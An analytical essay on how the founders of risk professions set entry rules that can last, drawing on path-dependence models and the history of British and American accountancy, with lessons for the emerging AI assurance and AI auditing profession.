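# How the first members of a new risk profession fix its lasting rules, and what this means for AI assurance

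## Founders' rules and how they can last

A risk profession is an occupation, such as auditing, safety inspection or credit rating, whose members make judgements about risk that other people rely on. Those people usually cannot check the work, so they look for a sign of competence, such as a title, a certificate or membership of a known body. Each sign depends on the judgement of someone who already had standing. Examiners who mark a candidate's paper, for example, once had to satisfy earlier examiners. A profession's founders had no existing members to examine them. They are the people or firms active when the first formal rules appear, and they often write those rules themselves, which means they set a test for work they already do.

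People who check AI systems for a living are now in that position. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a July opinion column, the state's AI safety statute requires an audit and describes a profession that does not exist. In November, Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, in the context of a White House accord on AI. Three days later, a working auditor asked for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because a credible market protects those who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so the rules would bind both Desai and the working auditor and might also favour them. Their views are still worth considering, because in a new field few others know the work well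 enough to write rules for it.

### The terms

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system or its developer can be trusted, and telling others the result. This definition follows the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan to build an AI assurance profession in Britain. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025).

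Certification is a statement by a body that a person, product or organisation meets set criteria. BABL AI and ForHumanity, two organisations that train AI auditors, certify them under their own programmes. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' institute had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a product certificate covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. This is one way round the problem of the first examiner, because the new field relies on the reputation of an established one.

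Accreditation, a level higher, is recognition that an organisation is competent to assess or certify others. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits organisations such as medical laboratories. In 2025 the UK government looked at certificates of skill in AI assurance and found that their quality was hard to establish and that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

A licence is the legal permission a person must have to do certain work or use a certain title. A dentist who practises without one breaks the law, whereas an AI auditor who lacks a certificate may lose a client.

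The other three terms concern people already in the occupation. A grandfather clause admits existing practitioners without the test that newcomers must pass. For example, a state might introduce an examination for lift inspectors but exempt anyone who has already inspected lifts for five years. Requalification requires people already admitted to prove their competence again, as the Law Society does when it re-accredits family lawyers. Without requalification, the veteran inspectors' exemption lasts their whole careers. Closure means limiting entry to an occupation so that those inside keep its income and standing, as when a professional body caps the number of trainees each year to hold fees up. Closure is hard to spot in practice because a difficult examination can both exclude incompetent candidates and limit competition.

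People both inside and outside the field mix these terms up. Groves and colleagues note that people in AI assurance apply "certification" to professionals, to firms and to products. They also cite a UK survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

### What founders settle

The first rules of a risk profession answer five questions, whether or not anyone puts them in so many words.

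1. Who may enter? Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that AI assurance needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They also thought it unlikely that one person would have all three in depth. An examination for individuals and a standard for teams would then let in different people.
2. Who is exempt? Founders can sit their own test, ask outsiders to examine them, or admit themselves on the strength of past work.
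3. Who pays? Often the party under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known as client-pays. In the glossary of Groves and colleagues this is second-party assurance, and only a reviewer with no contract with the assessed company counts as third-party. Everyday usage is looser, and "independent audit" can mean either.
4. Who governs? Somebody has to write the standards, hear complaints and expel members. Interviewees from several organisations told Groves and colleagues that their own organisation was best placed to lead on standards.
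5. What does a favourable opinion claim? A bias audit under the New York law reports an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. A tool can do well on that measure and still be bad at picking suitable candidates.

The fifth choice is easy to underrate. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, with very little effort or an enormous amount, and both would count as compliance. A reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell how much effort the company made.

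The choices also affect one another. Whoever governs can usually amend the other four rules. If founders exempt themselves from the examination and also fill the governing council, they will later vote on any proposal to make them requalify.

### How an early accident can last

In a path-dependent process, early events change which later outcomes are likely. This can happen without founders planning it, as the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory, shows. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) traces the model to work on the spread of disease, among other things. A person draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end.

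The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of four reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or one in five, so such a run is unsurprising. After it, the urn holds five red balls and one blue.

*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that the share of a colour is a martingale, which means that its expected future value equals its present value. For example, when five balls in six are red, the next draw changes the share of red to 6/7 with probability 5/6 and to 5/7 with probability 1/6, so the expected share is still 5/6. The four draws have therefore moved the expected long-run share of red from 1/2 to 5/6.

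If we start with fifty balls of each colour instead, drawing the same four reds moves the expected long-run share of red only to 54/104, about 52 per cent.

These are averages over many possible runs. In any single run, the share settles at a level determined by chance. According to Pemantle, that level follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the four red draws, red ends up in the minority in one run in 32. In the urn that began with a hundred balls, red ends up in the minority in about 35 runs in 100 after the same four draws.

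The colours could stand for two rival certificates of equal merit, with each new employer copying the choice of one earlier employer picked at random. The first few employers then have a large effect on which certificate dominates, and the hundredth has very little. The economist W. Brian Arthur used a version with stronger copying, which Pemantle describes, where the chance of adoption depends on market share raised to a power greater than one. In that version, one option ends up with the whole market, and it may be the worse one.

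A small change to the urn's rule can erase the lasting effect of early draws. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Over an endless run, the share then always returns to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other. With those numbers, however, halving the expected gap from one half takes roughly 2^500 times as many draws, too many for the return ever to be seen. If each draw adds two balls of its own colour and one of the other, it takes fewer than three times as many. For a profession, the comparison suggests that a small inflow of outsiders may change nothing in practice, while a large, steady one could erase the effects of the founders' luck within a generation.

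Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the chances for the next draw from a Pólya urn depend on how many balls of each colour people have already drawn, but not on the order of the draws. In professions, the order of decisions probably does matter. A body that decides who votes before it decides who must sit the examination may well end up with a different examination than one that makes these decisions in the reverse order.

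The urn model also leaves out motives, power and legislation. Founders gain income from exemptions, and a legislature can discard their rules and start again. The model counts every ball equally, although a few founders may control the procedure by which others join. Economic and voting models of founders' behaviour include some of these factors. The urn model does show that a lopsided result can last even if nobody planned it and neither side was better, so a rule's long life is weak evidence about why founders chose it.

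### Telling lock-in from mere persistence

Many old rules survive because they work. Others survive through lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become difficult or expensive, or because those who could switch do not want to, even though a feasible alternative might work better. Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

The question of whether another rule was feasible comes from an argument among economists. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice binds people later but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, though nobody could have known at the time. Only in the third did people fail to take a better arrangement that was known and attainable, then or since. Liebowitz and Margolis think this third kind is rare in markets because somebody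 can usually profit by correcting the mistake.

Puffert's *Path dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur in which users settle on the technique that is worse in the long run. Technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technique B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. After thirty adoptions each, both are worth 13, and from then on B is better. But each newcomer chooses A, because B is untried and still worth only 4. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert answers that this takes foresight, which people facing a new technique mostly lack.

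Both points apply to AI assurance, but to different choices. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors' methods lag behind the systems they examine, so a poor choice of test today may be an honest mistake of the second degree. Founders who exempt themselves from an examination, however, know that the alternative is to take it, so the question is whether anyone competent was available to grade them. Puffert adds that the three degrees don't account for winners and losers. This matters for entry rules, which can move income from newcomers to insiders whether or not the rules are efficient overall.

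A founders' rule is one chosen early, while the field was still small, like the urn when it held only two balls. The number of years since the field began is only a rough guide to this. A rule that a profession adopted in its fiftieth year after a scandal is not a founders' rule, however traditional it now looks. An early choice also doesn't settle what follows. In Page's example of common law, judges give weight to old decisions but still overturn some of them.

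Puffert contrasts two things that last on a railway, obsolete equipment and the track gauge. Owners keep using obsolete equipment until it wears out because they have already paid for it. The gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches began with horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and is still in use, although none of the equipment built to it in the early nineteenth century is. The gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever remains, and because neighbouring railways gain by sharing a gauge.

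Grandfather clauses tend to expire after forty years or so, as the people they admitted retire. A syllabus, a form of report or a seat on the council can last longer, because each new cohort has to fit in with the one before. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, makes a related comparison between durable capital and the channels and codes through which an organisation's members communicate. He also stresses that people coordinate without central direction because past experience has taught them what to expect of each other. If the form of an audit opinion changed, for example, clients who had learned to read the old one would have to learn the new one.

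Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that such self-reinforcing processes are likely to be common in politics. Page is more cautious about the mechanism, since a constraint can have the same effect. American employers came to provide health insurance partly because wartime controls stopped them from raising wages but let them add benefits. Unions and workers then came to expect the insurance, and a health system developed that catered to firms. In a profession, the constraint might be a statute that names one body's certificate. A rule may also last only because it still works, in which case it isn't locked in.

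The hardest of the four questions to answer is whether the rule survived a serious attempt at change, because many rules have never faced one. The QWERTY keyboard shows the difficulty. David's account, as Puffert retells it, was that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and that it then shut out the superior Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments in Dvorak's favour dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. If they are right, Dvorak's failure is weak evidence of lock-in, since so small a gain may not have been worth the cost of retraining typists. A serious attempt needs an alternative that is clearly worth having and backers who can impose it, such as a legislature or paying clients. If a founders' rule gives way the first time such backers push, its earlier survival was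 not a sign of lock-in. If it holds, the next question is who defended it and what they stood to lose.

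## How the first accountants admitted themselves, 1854 to 1917

Accountancy was among the first risk professions to write formal entry rules, and its records show in some detail which applicants had to prove what. A group of Edinburgh accountants formed a society in 1853 and obtained a royal charter in 1854. Kedslie (1987), in *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Formation and Policies*, found that the most important single reason was a proposed change to Scottish bankruptcy law. Bankruptcy work was their main professional interest, and they wanted to keep it.

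### Founders and newcomers in Britain

The Edinburgh organisers chose the first members by invitation. *Constructing the well qualified chartered accountant in England and Wales* (Anderson, Edwards and Chandler, 2005) reports that they picked men with suitable experience, generally from their own social class. The society held its first oral examinations in 1855 and its first written ones in 1864, when the founders were already members. *Social closure and the incorporation of the Society of Accountants in Edinburgh* (Lee, 2010) examines whether the founders shut out Edinburgh's other accountants.

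Later entrants normally served a five-year apprenticeship and passed examinations. *Certified Public Accountants* (Scott, 1910), a survey of accountancy laws for Wisconsin's legislative reference department, reports that Edinburgh's society charged 100 guineas for the apprenticeship and another 100 for admission, or £210 in all. A newly qualified accountant in late nineteenth-century England earned about £100 a year. Glasgow's society charged nothing for the apprenticeship and 50 guineas for admission. Edinburgh's higher charges favoured sons of families with money but did not pay for a stricter test, because the two societies shared an examining board by then.

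England followed on 11 May 1880, when a royal charter merged five societies into the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Members of the five societies could join without a further test. Many had got into those societies easily. The Liverpool society held no exams, and in 1879 the secretary of the leading London body acknowledged that it often waived its exams. Accountants outside the five could also join without an exam if they had practised for three years or worked for a public accountant for five.

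The new institute's council refused about one application in seven. The institute's first annual report, quoted in Boys (2004), *The mystery of the missing members*, listed 606 members admitted by the council by May 1882 and 106 applications refused.

Yearly figures from Anderson and colleagues, grouped here into longer periods, show how slowly the examination took over as the way in.

| Years of admission | Passed the final examination | Admitted without it | Share without it |
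|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1882 | 15 | 1,264 | 99% |
| 1883–1887 | 337 | 236 | 41% |
| 1888–1892 | 351 | 126 | 26% |
| 1893–1898 | 682 | 200 | 23% |
| 1899–1900 | 273 | 17 | 6% |
| All years | 1,658 | 1,843 | 53% |

Only 600 of the 1,843 were founders in the strict sense. Another 1,129 qualified through their years in practice or service. The remaining 114 entered by a route that the council opened in 1893, thirteen years after the charter, for people with ten years' experience and the approval of three-quarters of the council.

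Anderson and colleagues think the council wanted to add practitioners of some standing. Over 40 per cent of those admitted under the new exemption already belonged to the Society of Accountants and Auditors, a rival body founded in 1885 that was growing four times as fast. When the council admitted W. Grisewood in 1899, it noted in its minutes that he had "several large audits". An exemption can evidently help a professional body recruit members long after its founders are established.

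Members who had sat the examinations resented this, and some advertised themselves as chartered accountants "by examination". At an annual meeting, critics proposed that the ten-year men take a test and that the council admit no more than three of them a year, but they lost the vote. The council nevertheless repealed the rule in 1904, and only 15 people entered without an examination between 1901 and 1920.

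Everyone else had to serve five years under articles, a contract with a practising member, or three years if they had a degree. Before starting, a trainee sat a three-day preliminary examination that included Latin, algebra, Euclid and the history of England. An 1892 letter to *The Accountant*, the profession's weekly, said the chief object of this paper was "to keep the profession select". The trainee's family usually paid the member a premium, often between 100 and 300 guineas, and he normally received no salary. On average about two-thirds of candidates passed the final examination, but the rate fell from 82 per cent in June 1889 to 43 per cent two years later, a fall that one correspondent suspected was due to the examiners rather than the candidates.

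Women could not enter by either route. All the institute's founders were men. Mary Harris Smith, an accountant, applied repeatedly, and in 1896 the institute refused her request to sit the examinations. The ban ended only when Parliament made it illegal in 1919. ICAEW's *Mary Harris Smith* records that she became the first female chartered accountant in May 1920, at the age of 75. Unexamined entry had almost ceased by the time the institute admitted her.

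The institute suspended or expelled 18 per cent of the members it admitted in its first three years, against 12 per cent of those it admitted from 1883 to 1899. W. B. Peat, a later president, complained of 96 "nondescripts" elected on a single day in September 1880, of whom 22 were eventually struck off. The figures suggest that the founders admitted people too easily. They are a poor test of the examination's effect, though, because more than a quarter of the later group had not passed it either. The institute could also discipline members for bankruptcy or unpaid fees, which reveal little about the quality of their audits.

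### The New York law of 1896

American accountants first sought a law from the New York legislature, but their bill failed in the Senate in 1895. A second bill, supported by the New York Clearing House and most of the state's banks, became law on 17 April 1896. Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* printed the law, which has five short sections.

Section 1 created the title "certified public accountant", or CPA, and barred everyone else from using it. An applicant had to be over 21, be of good moral character, and be a citizen or have formally declared an intention to become one. He also had to live in the state or have a regular place of business there. The law protected only the title, so anyone could still keep books, audit accounts and advertise for clients without it. Clients still chose and paid their auditors.

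Section 2 gave control of the examination to the regents of the University of the State of New York, who oversee education in the state. They could appoint three examiners, and after 1897 all three had to be certified public accountants. Fees were to cover the cost of the examination, with any surplus going to the state treasury, so the board could not profit by attracting or failing more candidates. The regents could also revoke a certificate after a hearing.

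The grandfather clause in section 3 gave the regents discretion to waive the examination for anyone who had practised in New York "on his own account" for more than a year before the act, provided he applied within a year of its passage. An assistant would have had to sit the examination even after ten years in a firm. The application period seems to have reopened later, since Scott gives the deadline as 1 September 1901. Section 4 made any violation a misdemeanour, and section 5 brought the act into force at once.

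Nobody yet held a certificate, so the drafters let the regents, who were not accountants, choose examiners without one for the first twenty months. From 1898 the regents could choose examiners only from within the profession, including people who had never sat the examination themselves.

*Accountancy; Accountants' department; Profession of accountancy; State Board of Examiners* (Davies, 1896) describes the first board of examiners. Davies had served on the committee that lobbied for the bill, so his praise of it deserves some caution, but the names and posts are clear enough. The examiners were Charles Sprague, who ran a savings bank and had once headed the Institute of Accounts, a New York society; Charles Haskins, a partner in the accounting firm Haskins & Sells; and Frank Broaker, vice-president of the American Association of Public Accountants, the body behind the bill.

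Broaker took part in nearly every stage. In 1893 he sued a client who thought his work was worth $1 an hour rather than the $3 he charged. He won, but the Journal of Accountancy's *Institute Receives Papers From First CPA* (1998) reports that he expected such disputes to continue until the state recognised accountants as professionals. He helped draft the bill and spoke for it before committees of both houses. He then sat on the first board, helped prepare the first examination and received certificate no. 1.

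He had been in practice since at least 1889, so he met the conditions for a waiver, and passing an exam he had helped to write would not have shown much anyway. In 1897 he published a manual that became known as the first CPA review book, and his school offered the first preparation class. He may have been the best person to teach the subject, but he both helped to write the exam and prepared candidates for it. Organisations that both train and certify AI auditors now have a similar conflict of interest.

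An examination was a feasible alternative to the waiver. *Public Accountancy in the United States*, Webster's address for the national institute's fiftieth anniversary, describes the Institute of Accounts, which dated from 1882. The Institute admitted people to its higher grades only after "searching examinations" and called some of them "certified accountants". If that is right, New York already had a test and people able to mark it, including one of the three men on the new board. It is uncertain how searching the examinations were, because the society's records had disappeared and Webster relied on letters from three surviving members. English and Scottish examination papers were also available to copy.

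New York set its entry rules in a statute that did not bar women, so officials had no written ground to refuse Christine Ross. She sat the examination in June 1898 and came second or third in her group. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the regents then held up her certificate because of her sex. She received certificate no. 143 on 21 December 1899. The delay was unjust, but she had her certificate twenty years before Harris Smith could join the English institute.

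### Waivers from state to state

Other legislatures copied the New York pattern. In *Some Early Accountancy Examiners*, Webster counted 644 certificates issued in seven of the first nine states between 1896 and 1905, mostly by waiver of examination. Forty-six men served as examiners in those years, and each state held between one and twenty examinations.

Webster thought the waivers proper, and there is a practical case for them. A title that most established firms lacked would have meant little to a banker choosing an auditor, and veterans with large practices might have fought the law if it had made them take an examination alongside their own clerks. The act took away nobody's right to work, so admitting the first members generously did less harm to uncertified accountants than it would have under a licence. But such a waiver gives the same title to people who passed an examination and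 people who had been in business for a year or more, so the public cannot tell from the title which route an accountant took.

Scott's survey covers waivers in 21 states, and the terms vary a good deal:

- Maryland asked only that a person be in practice there when the act passed, while California, Pennsylvania and several others wanted three years.
- Louisiana accepted five years' work as an accountant or bookkeeper, with a deadline of 90 days.
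- Montana required three years' practice, a high-school education and an applicant "personally known to the board" as competent.
- Nebraska gave certificates without examination to members of the state association of public accountants.

Montana and Nebraska show how far founders could choose their own colleagues. In Montana, an accountant the board had never met could not use the waiver, however good their work. Nebraska in effect left the decision to a private society, much as the English charter had left it to five predecessor societies. Elsewhere, practitioners at least qualified on facts an outsider could check, such as years in business.

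Almost all the clauses for existing practitioners set a deadline, usually between 90 days and a year. This limited how many people were exempted, but not how long each could use the title. Someone who was 33 in 1896, as Broaker was, could still have been signing reports in the 1930s.

### One examination for the whole country

By 1917 there were 44 state laws, and the national body, the American Institute of Accountants, thought they varied too much. An article from that July, reprinted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Looking Back* (2005), complained of the "widest diversity of language, intent, effect and administration". The Institute, which had succeeded Broaker's association the year before, held its own membership examination that June. It offered the questions to any state board that would hold the examination on the same dates and under the Institute's rules.

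Three states immediately accepted the American Institute of Accountants' offer of its examination. Some boards feared a loss of prestige, and others found that their statutes were an obstacle. One would expect such problems once separate bodies have each built up an examination, and they delayed uniformity. The Institute's *Report of Board of Examiners* (1930) lists 29 states, not including New York, that used its questions in November 1929. *What it was like to take the 1917 CPA Exam* (Granados, 2016) records that all states had adopted the examination by 1952, 35 years after the first offer.

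Entry was now much harder for newcomers than it had been for the founders, most of whom had joined by showing that they were already in business. In the year to May 1930 the institute's examiners passed 110 candidates outright, about one in ten, gave 119 a conditional result and failed 814.

The content of the examinations changed less than who controlled them. In 1910 Utah, Virginia and Washington all tested theory of accounts, practical accounting, auditing and commercial law. The national examination of 1917 had papers in auditing, commercial law, and accounting theory and practice. One question asked candidates to depreciate an $81 machine over four years by three methods, and another asked what makes a sale legally valid. Teaching and textbooks had developed around these subjects, and a board could join the national scheme without requiring its candidates to learn very different material.

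The shift also gave a private association of practitioners the job of writing the questions, though state boards still issued the certificates. The boards' national association, NASBA, traces its roots to a meeting in 1908, before the national examination existed, but was formally established only in 1935 (NASBA, 2007). In between, examiners from the accountants' institute customarily invited the boards that used their test to a special meeting each year. NASBA's first president, Homer Dunn, came from Haskins & Sells, the firm of one of New York's first three examiners. NASBA is now independent of the institute and describes its purpose as serving the public through the boards.

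### Where the founders' control ended

The backers of the 1896 law had hoped for more than a title. The commentary published alongside Davies's article predicted that legislation would eventually bar the unqualified from practice, as it did in law and medicine. Fifty years later, according to *College Education As a Requirement for Public Accountants in New York State* (1946), New York still allowed accountants without a certificate to compete with those who had passed the examinations.

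Oklahoma went further and barred uncertified accountants from practising publicly for pay, but its supreme court struck down the ban in 1924 in *State v. Riedell*. The judges held that the ban interfered with property and private contracts without enough benefit to the public, and that it tended to create a monopoly. Accountants needed a stronger public reason to reserve the work for themselves than to persuade a legislature to reserve the letters CPA.

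Several states reached a compromise that resembled the founders' own grandfather clause. They limited public practice to people on an official register, then opened a second class of "public accountant" for those already working without a CPA certificate. Many states closed this class to newcomers after a set date, so that it would shrink as its members retired. CPAs had to accept this concession to people the first clause had missed in order to get the market restricted.

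The exemptions faded in much the same way in England and New York. In England, unexamined entry had almost stopped by 1901. New York added a college requirement for candidates in 1938, and its law came to forbid the examination waivers it had once allowed. The text that FindLaw lists as in force until 21 November 2026 made a written examination a requirement that "may not be waived". None of these changes took certificates from those who already held them, and few of the original beneficiaries can have been left to object by the time the rules tightened.

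The protected title and the written examination outlived the exempt generation. Neither is strong evidence of lock-in, because both still help clients who cannot judge an auditor's work. It is less clear that practitioners' seats on the boards do. In 1896 the regents could appoint a savings-bank president whether or not he held a certificate, but the act removed that freedom after 1897. When the Washington State Legislature created a new board in 1949, it reserved three of the five seats for CPAs.

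## Who hires the auditor and what an audit promises, 1896 to today

Entry rules determine who may sign an audit report. Two other early norms cover how much the auditor promises to find and who hires and pays the auditor. Critics tend to attack both together after a scandal, but the norms have separate histories. In 1896, English judges limited what auditors promise to find, and standard-setters have expanded it since. The practice of companies paying their own auditors entered American federal law in 1933 and continues today.

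### The watchdog judgment

From 1890 to 1893 the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company overstated the quantity and value of the cotton and yarn in its mills. The company paid dividends out of profits it had not made, and it collapsed in 1894. *The Duties of Auditors*, a July 1896 editorial in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, reprinted much of the judgment that made the case famous.

The auditors took the stock figure from a journal signed by the manager and marked it "as per manager's certificate" in the balance sheet. Anyone who compared the journal with the company's other books, which showed how much cotton it bought and how much yarn it sold, would have seen that the mills could not have held that much stock. The first judge thought the auditors should have suspected something and ordered them to make good the dividends. In 1896 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the order.

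Lord Justice Lindley reasoned that an auditor is not an insurer and owes only reasonable care and skill. How much care is reasonable depends on whether anything has aroused suspicion. Nothing had in this case, because everyone who knew the manager trusted him. Taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty. Lindley also objected to the idea that an auditor is "bound to be suspicious". Lord Justice Lopes agreed, and added that the auditor is a watchdog but not a bloodhound. Chandler (1998) reports in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* that the comparison was already in common use.

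A year earlier, however, the same court had held an auditor of the London and General Bank liable for a dividend, because he had warned the directors about doubtful loans but then let a misleading balance sheet go to the shareholders. Auditors therefore had to report what they knew and follow up anything that looked wrong, but they did not have to search for problems when nothing seemed suspicious.

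When the first edition of L. R. Dicksee's textbook *Auditing* appeared in 1892, accountants disagreed about their duties. Chandler (1996) recounts in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* that the two rulings seemed to settle the matter. So the courts, rather than the profession's founders, wrote this rule, but the judges based it on what auditors already did. Lindley noted that nobody had thought of putting the mill's books together in that way until suspicion arose. Under this kind of test, auditors are excused for omitting whatever the whole profession omits, though the test also becomes stricter as the profession's habits improve.

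One London newspaper complained that the ruling reduced auditors to counting machines. The Herald disagreed, arguing that an accountant could not be an expert in every branch of commerce. An opinion in a later Supreme Court of Canada case applied Lopes's words to auditors who had missed a cashier's thefts for nearly six years.

### How the promise grew

American accountants at first used bolder language, "certifying" a company's accounts until about 1931, when they dropped the word from their reports and offered an opinion instead. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), a study for a commission set up by the accountants' institute, traces the change. In 1933 nine leading firms told the New York Stock Exchange that an audit of a large company would not normally uncover theft by employees, because such companies relied on their own internal checks. George May, the senior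 partner of Price Waterhouse, wrote that if a theft went unnoticed, accountants might accept blame for an error of judgement but no financial responsibility.

A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins soon tested that position. In December 1938 investigators discovered that its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented about $19 million of stock and customers' debts, out of assets of some $87 million. May's own firm had audited the company for years without physically checking the stock or writing to the customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934 to police the markets, found that accountants generally recommended both steps and often took them, but that the profession did not require either. In 1939, 43 years after the Kingston judgment, the institute made both steps standard procedure, and American auditors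 had to be present when a company counted its stock.

The duty to look for fraud changed more slowly. In 1960 the institute still told its members that an ordinary audit was not designed to disclose fraud and that nobody could rely on it to do so. In 1977 it asked them to plan a search for irregularities large enough to matter, and in 1988 to design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting them. In its 1988 standard, it also told them to assume neither that managers were dishonest nor that their honesty was beyond question, whereas Lopes had let auditors assume honesty until something looked wrong. From 2002 an audit team had to discuss how fraud might occur at the client.

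"Reasonable assurance" means a high level of confidence, short of certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could influence a reasonable investor. If a company earns $100 million before tax, its auditor might follow a common rule of thumb and set the threshold near $5 million. The auditor could then do the job properly and still miss a cashier stealing $50,000 a year. Many readers of audit reports expect more. The commission for which Wiesen wrote found that many also thought the accounts were the auditor's statement, though management prepares them.

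Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* that although auditors examine potential fraud, their primary function is to produce comfort. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, applies this view to newer kinds of audit. The reforms of 1939 count against a strong version of the claim, since an auditor who watches the inventory count and writes to the debtors has a fair chance of catching a company that invents inventory and debts. Power's claim fits better where an auditor checks that a procedure exists without testing what it achieves.

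### Congress and the government auditors, 1933

The Herald had published its editorial because J. A. Millar, a member of New Zealand's parliament, wanted government-licensed auditors to check every company's books. The newspaper agreed that the existing system was inadequate, but thought that an official "flying round the colony" could not judge which of a company's debtors would pay. It also pointed out that Millar's bill let companies keep their customers' ledgers closed unless a judge ordered otherwise. That was a drafting fault and a weak argument against state audit itself. The doubt about officials' local knowledge is more serious, and it came up again in Washington.

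After the crash of 1929, Congress considered a bill to make companies disclose their finances before selling securities to the public. Early drafts called for an audit only if a company's filing looked doubtful (Fritz, 2012). The Senate's version would have had government staff do the audits. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants and managing partner of Haskins & Sells, asked the Senate banking committee to require independent public accountants instead.

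Carter told the senators that 85 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. He argued that a firm that had audited a company for 20 years knew its accounts and their pitfalls, and could examine them faster and more cheaply than an official. When Senator Reynolds suggested that the government hire five or six hundred accountants, Carter doubted that they would leave private practice and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. Carter answered "our conscience" when Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

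He also told the committee that partners charged $100 a day and juniors $15 or $20, and that the average company paid $500 to $700 a year. In 1934 May told the same committee that an annual audit of Standard Oil of New Jersey would cost at least $250,000, and no senator asked about the difference. The figures could both be right, because Standard Oil had several hundred subsidiaries, but Wiesen suspects that each man chose the number that suited him. Carter wanted to avoid federal auditors, whereas May apparently did not want compulsory annual audits.

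Accounts differ on how carefully Congress considered using government auditors instead. In 1958 the SEC said the Senate committee had considered the question at length, and Fritz says much the same. Wiesen read the transcripts and found little sign of this. Senators repeated questions that Carter had already answered, and the chairman hurried him along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. The committee meant to fund federal audits from registration fees, which would have covered only very limited work. It did not examine how federal audits of banks and railways had gone, and Wiesen thinks they had not gone well. The senators discussed competence and cost but hardly mentioned independence, even though government auditors would not have been paid directly by the companies they examined. Wiesen's account is more convincing because it relies on what the senators said at the time.

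The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to file accounts certified by an independent public or certified accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC require the same for annual reports. Federal law thus guaranteed accountants a market, which the American Accounting Association's *Arthur Hazelton Carter* calls an "audit franchise". Public accountants without the CPA certificate could also do the work, so CPAs had no monopoly. Congress also kept the word "certified" for the accounts, although Carter had insisted that no one could give more than an opinion.

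In other respects the laws were less favorable to auditors. They gave the SEC the power to prescribe accounting methods, although it soon left most of the detail to the profession because it lacked the staff. The 1933 act also let investors sue auditors over false accounts in an offering unless the auditors could show that they had made a reasonable investigation. Two years earlier, in the *Ultramares* case, New York's highest court had refused to make auditors liable to a lender for negligence alone. William O. Douglas, whom Wiesen counts among the act's main draftsmen, wrote that the act gave buyers of securities at least as much protection as that lender had sought.

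Congress might also have licensed auditors itself. John A. Cooper, a prominent CPA, had proposed national registration in 1899. A chairman of the Federal Trade Commission later made a similar proposal, which the institute opposed. At the 1934 hearings, the commission's chief counsel, Robert Healy, said he would be pleased to see federal licences and auditors who reported to shareholders instead of directors. The committee's chairman replied that they already had enough to deal with.

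### From McKesson to Enron

The McKesson scandal also raised the question of who should choose the auditor. In its 1940 report, the SEC recommended that directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and that shareholders vote on the choice. Congress applied much of this to investment funds the same year. In the Senate hearings, *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies* (1940), a witness explained that directors with no financial tie to the fund's manager would choose the accountant. Another witness, speaking for the accountants, told senators that the profession policed itself and knew of no ethical breach that had gone unpunished. Managers at most other companies went on choosing their auditors.

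A run of corporate failures and foreign bribery cases led Congress to examine auditing again in the 1970s. In 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf proposed that the federal government set auditing standards and inspect auditors' work. In 1977 the subcommittee said that Congress had not studied the audit system thoroughly in more than 40 years, but it was willing to let the profession reform itself first. The institute responded that year with a programme in which firms reviewed one another and a board of outsiders oversaw the reviews. Congress did not enact the staff's proposals.

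Peer review failed conspicuously with Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron restated several years of profits in November 2001 and went bankrupt in December. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche finished its peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

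The telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a larger fraud that June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, and changed several of the profession's arrangements for auditing listed companies.

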